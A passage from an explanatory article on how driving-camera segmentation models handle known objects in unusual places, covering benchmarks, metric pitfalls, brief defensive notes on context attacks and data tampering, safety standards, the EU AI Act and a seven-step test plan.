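### Known objects in unexpected places

A segmentation model's reliance on context is most likely to show when a known object appears in an unusual location, which *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen et al., 2021) calls a *contextual anomaly*. The paper's examples are a tree that a storm has blown onto the street, traffic cones around an oil spill that is no longer visible, and a car parked on the sidewalk. It distinguishes these from unfamiliar objects, such as a bear in a residential area, and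 from familiar objects in unusual numbers, such as the people at a demonstration.

Methods for finding unfamiliar objects can miss contextual anomalies. One approach trains a network to compress and rebuild normal images, then flags regions that it rebuilds badly. It may rebuild a fallen tree well because the training images contain many trees. Another approach flags regions where the segmentation network's highest class probability is low. This fails if the network has learned to label the area between two lane markings as road and gives the tree that label with a probability of 0.97.

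Benchmarks for road obstacles test part of this ability. SegmentMeIfYouCan, released in 2021, has one task for objects of unfamiliar classes and another for any object on the road, familiar or not. The second task includes contextual anomalies, but its scores don't separate the reasons a method misses an object. A method may miss a crate on the road because the crate is small, unfamiliar, or out of place. Testing the method on a photo of the same crate in its usual place, at the same distance and in the same light, would help separate the last cause from the others.

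Obstacle scores are also easy to misread because obstacles are small. Suppose an image has a million road pixels and an obstacle covers 1,000 of them. A detector that marks 95 percent of the obstacle's pixels and 1 percent of the rest marks 950 pixels correctly and 9,990 wrongly. Fewer than one in ten of the marked pixels belong to the obstacle, so a car that braked for every marked pixel would stop constantly. Developers therefore have to raise the alarm threshold or filter the results, and either change can remove real obstacles.

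### Deliberate interference

Reliance on surroundings also matters for security. If a model labels an object partly from what is nearby, an attacker can cause an error by changing the scene around the object, without altering or hiding the object itself, so protecting or inspecting only the object is not enough.

Someone could also tamper with the training data, since developers often use images and masks from outside their own organisation. Abbasi, Gong and colleagues (2025) found in *ConSeg* that such tampering works better when it fits the co-occurrence patterns that a segmentation model learns. Ordinary test scores are weak evidence that a model is secure against this, because a compromised model can perform normally on unaltered images.

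Developers can reduce the risk by recording where their data came from, limiting who can change it, and testing on images they collected themselves. Tests that change an object's surroundings also help because they measure how much influence an attacker could gain without touching the object.

### What standards and law require

ISO 21448, an international road-vehicle standard published in June 2022, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, as when a camera works perfectly but the software misinterprets its pictures. Developers following the standard look for *triggering conditions*, the circumstances in which such a weakness leads to dangerous behaviour, and work to reduce the risk from both known and unknown scenarios. In these terms, a person crossing away from a crosswalk was a triggering condition in Tempe, and the missing goal was a gap in the specification. A network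 that missed people in unusual places because of its training would have a performance weakness instead.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies more specifically to AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it derive their dataset requirements from the system's safety requirements and look for gaps in the data that could make the system unsafe. Neither standard sets a maximum error rate for objects in unusual surroundings, so developers have to choose and justify their own.

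Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, which has been in force since August 2024, requires datasets for high-risk systems to be relevant and sufficiently representative, and to take into account the geographical and contextual setting in which people will use the system. Developers must also identify gaps in the data. Article 15 requires measures against tampering with training data. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The duties don't apply directly to cars, which have their own approval rules, but the Commission must take them into account when it writes new vehicle rules on AI safety components.

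Representative data is necessary but not sufficient, because a sample that matches a city's streets contains too few people in unexpected places to measure how often a model misses them. A test set therefore needs many more unusual cases than such a sample contains, with separate scores for them.

### A test plan

The following plan is for a segmentation model in a car, but most of it also applies to damage mapping.

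1. **List the combinations that could cause harm.** Start with the classes whose loss would be dangerous, such as people and stopped vehicles, and use the training masks to find what usually accompanies them. Use conditional shares as well as NPMI. Add contextual anomalies such as fallen trees. Mark the cases in which the surroundings are part of the definition of the label, as in xBD's floods, and score them separately.

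2. **Estimate how common these cases are in the area of use.** Take a random sample of scenes from the actual roads, including at night and during roadworks. Then repeat the İslahiye calculation with the estimated share and with a share several times higher, because a storm or a festival can change it within a day.

3. **Collect real examples, in pairs where possible.** Photograph the same car in a parking space and standing in a traffic lane, at the same distance. If a model misses none of the objects in 300 separate unusual scenes, developers can be 95 percent confident that its miss rate in scenes of that kind is below about 1 percent. A hundred frames of one scene still count as one scene.

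4. **Report usual and unusual cases separately.** Guo and colleagues recommend publishing both results beside the overall score, along with how often a label changes when the neighbourhood does. Count missed objects and false alarms separately. Reliably detecting a rise in misses from 5 to 10 percent takes about 430 separate objects in each group.

5. **Change the surroundings and keep the object.** Erase its usual companion or move it to an unusual place. As a control, make an edit of the same size that leaves the companion in place, or move the object to another usual place. Report clear and ambiguous objects separately. Don't use the same editing method to make the training images.

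6. **Test the whole driving system.** Replay the scenes that the network got wrong with tracking, the other sensors and path planning switched on. Include errors that last for several seconds, and test at the highest speed the system allows. The Ford model in the Philadelphia crash had done well in the braking tests of three safety organisations, but their fastest test with a stopped car was at about 50 mph.

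7. **Set limits in advance and keep the evidence.** Decide what miss rate would prevent release before running the tests. In use, save full-resolution images, the network's outputs and the software version for at least several seconds before any crash. Repeat the tests whenever the network, the cameras or the area of use changes.

Comparing the results of steps 3 and 5 can help developers choose a remedy. If a model misses real objects in unusual places but its labels hardly change when the surroundings are edited, the objects are probably rare or hard to see, and more examples of them should help. If the labels also change with the surroundings, and the controls have little effect, developers should try to reduce the model's dependence on context. If the model makes errors only on the edited images, the editing may be at fault, or the real test may contain too few of the combinations that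 matter.
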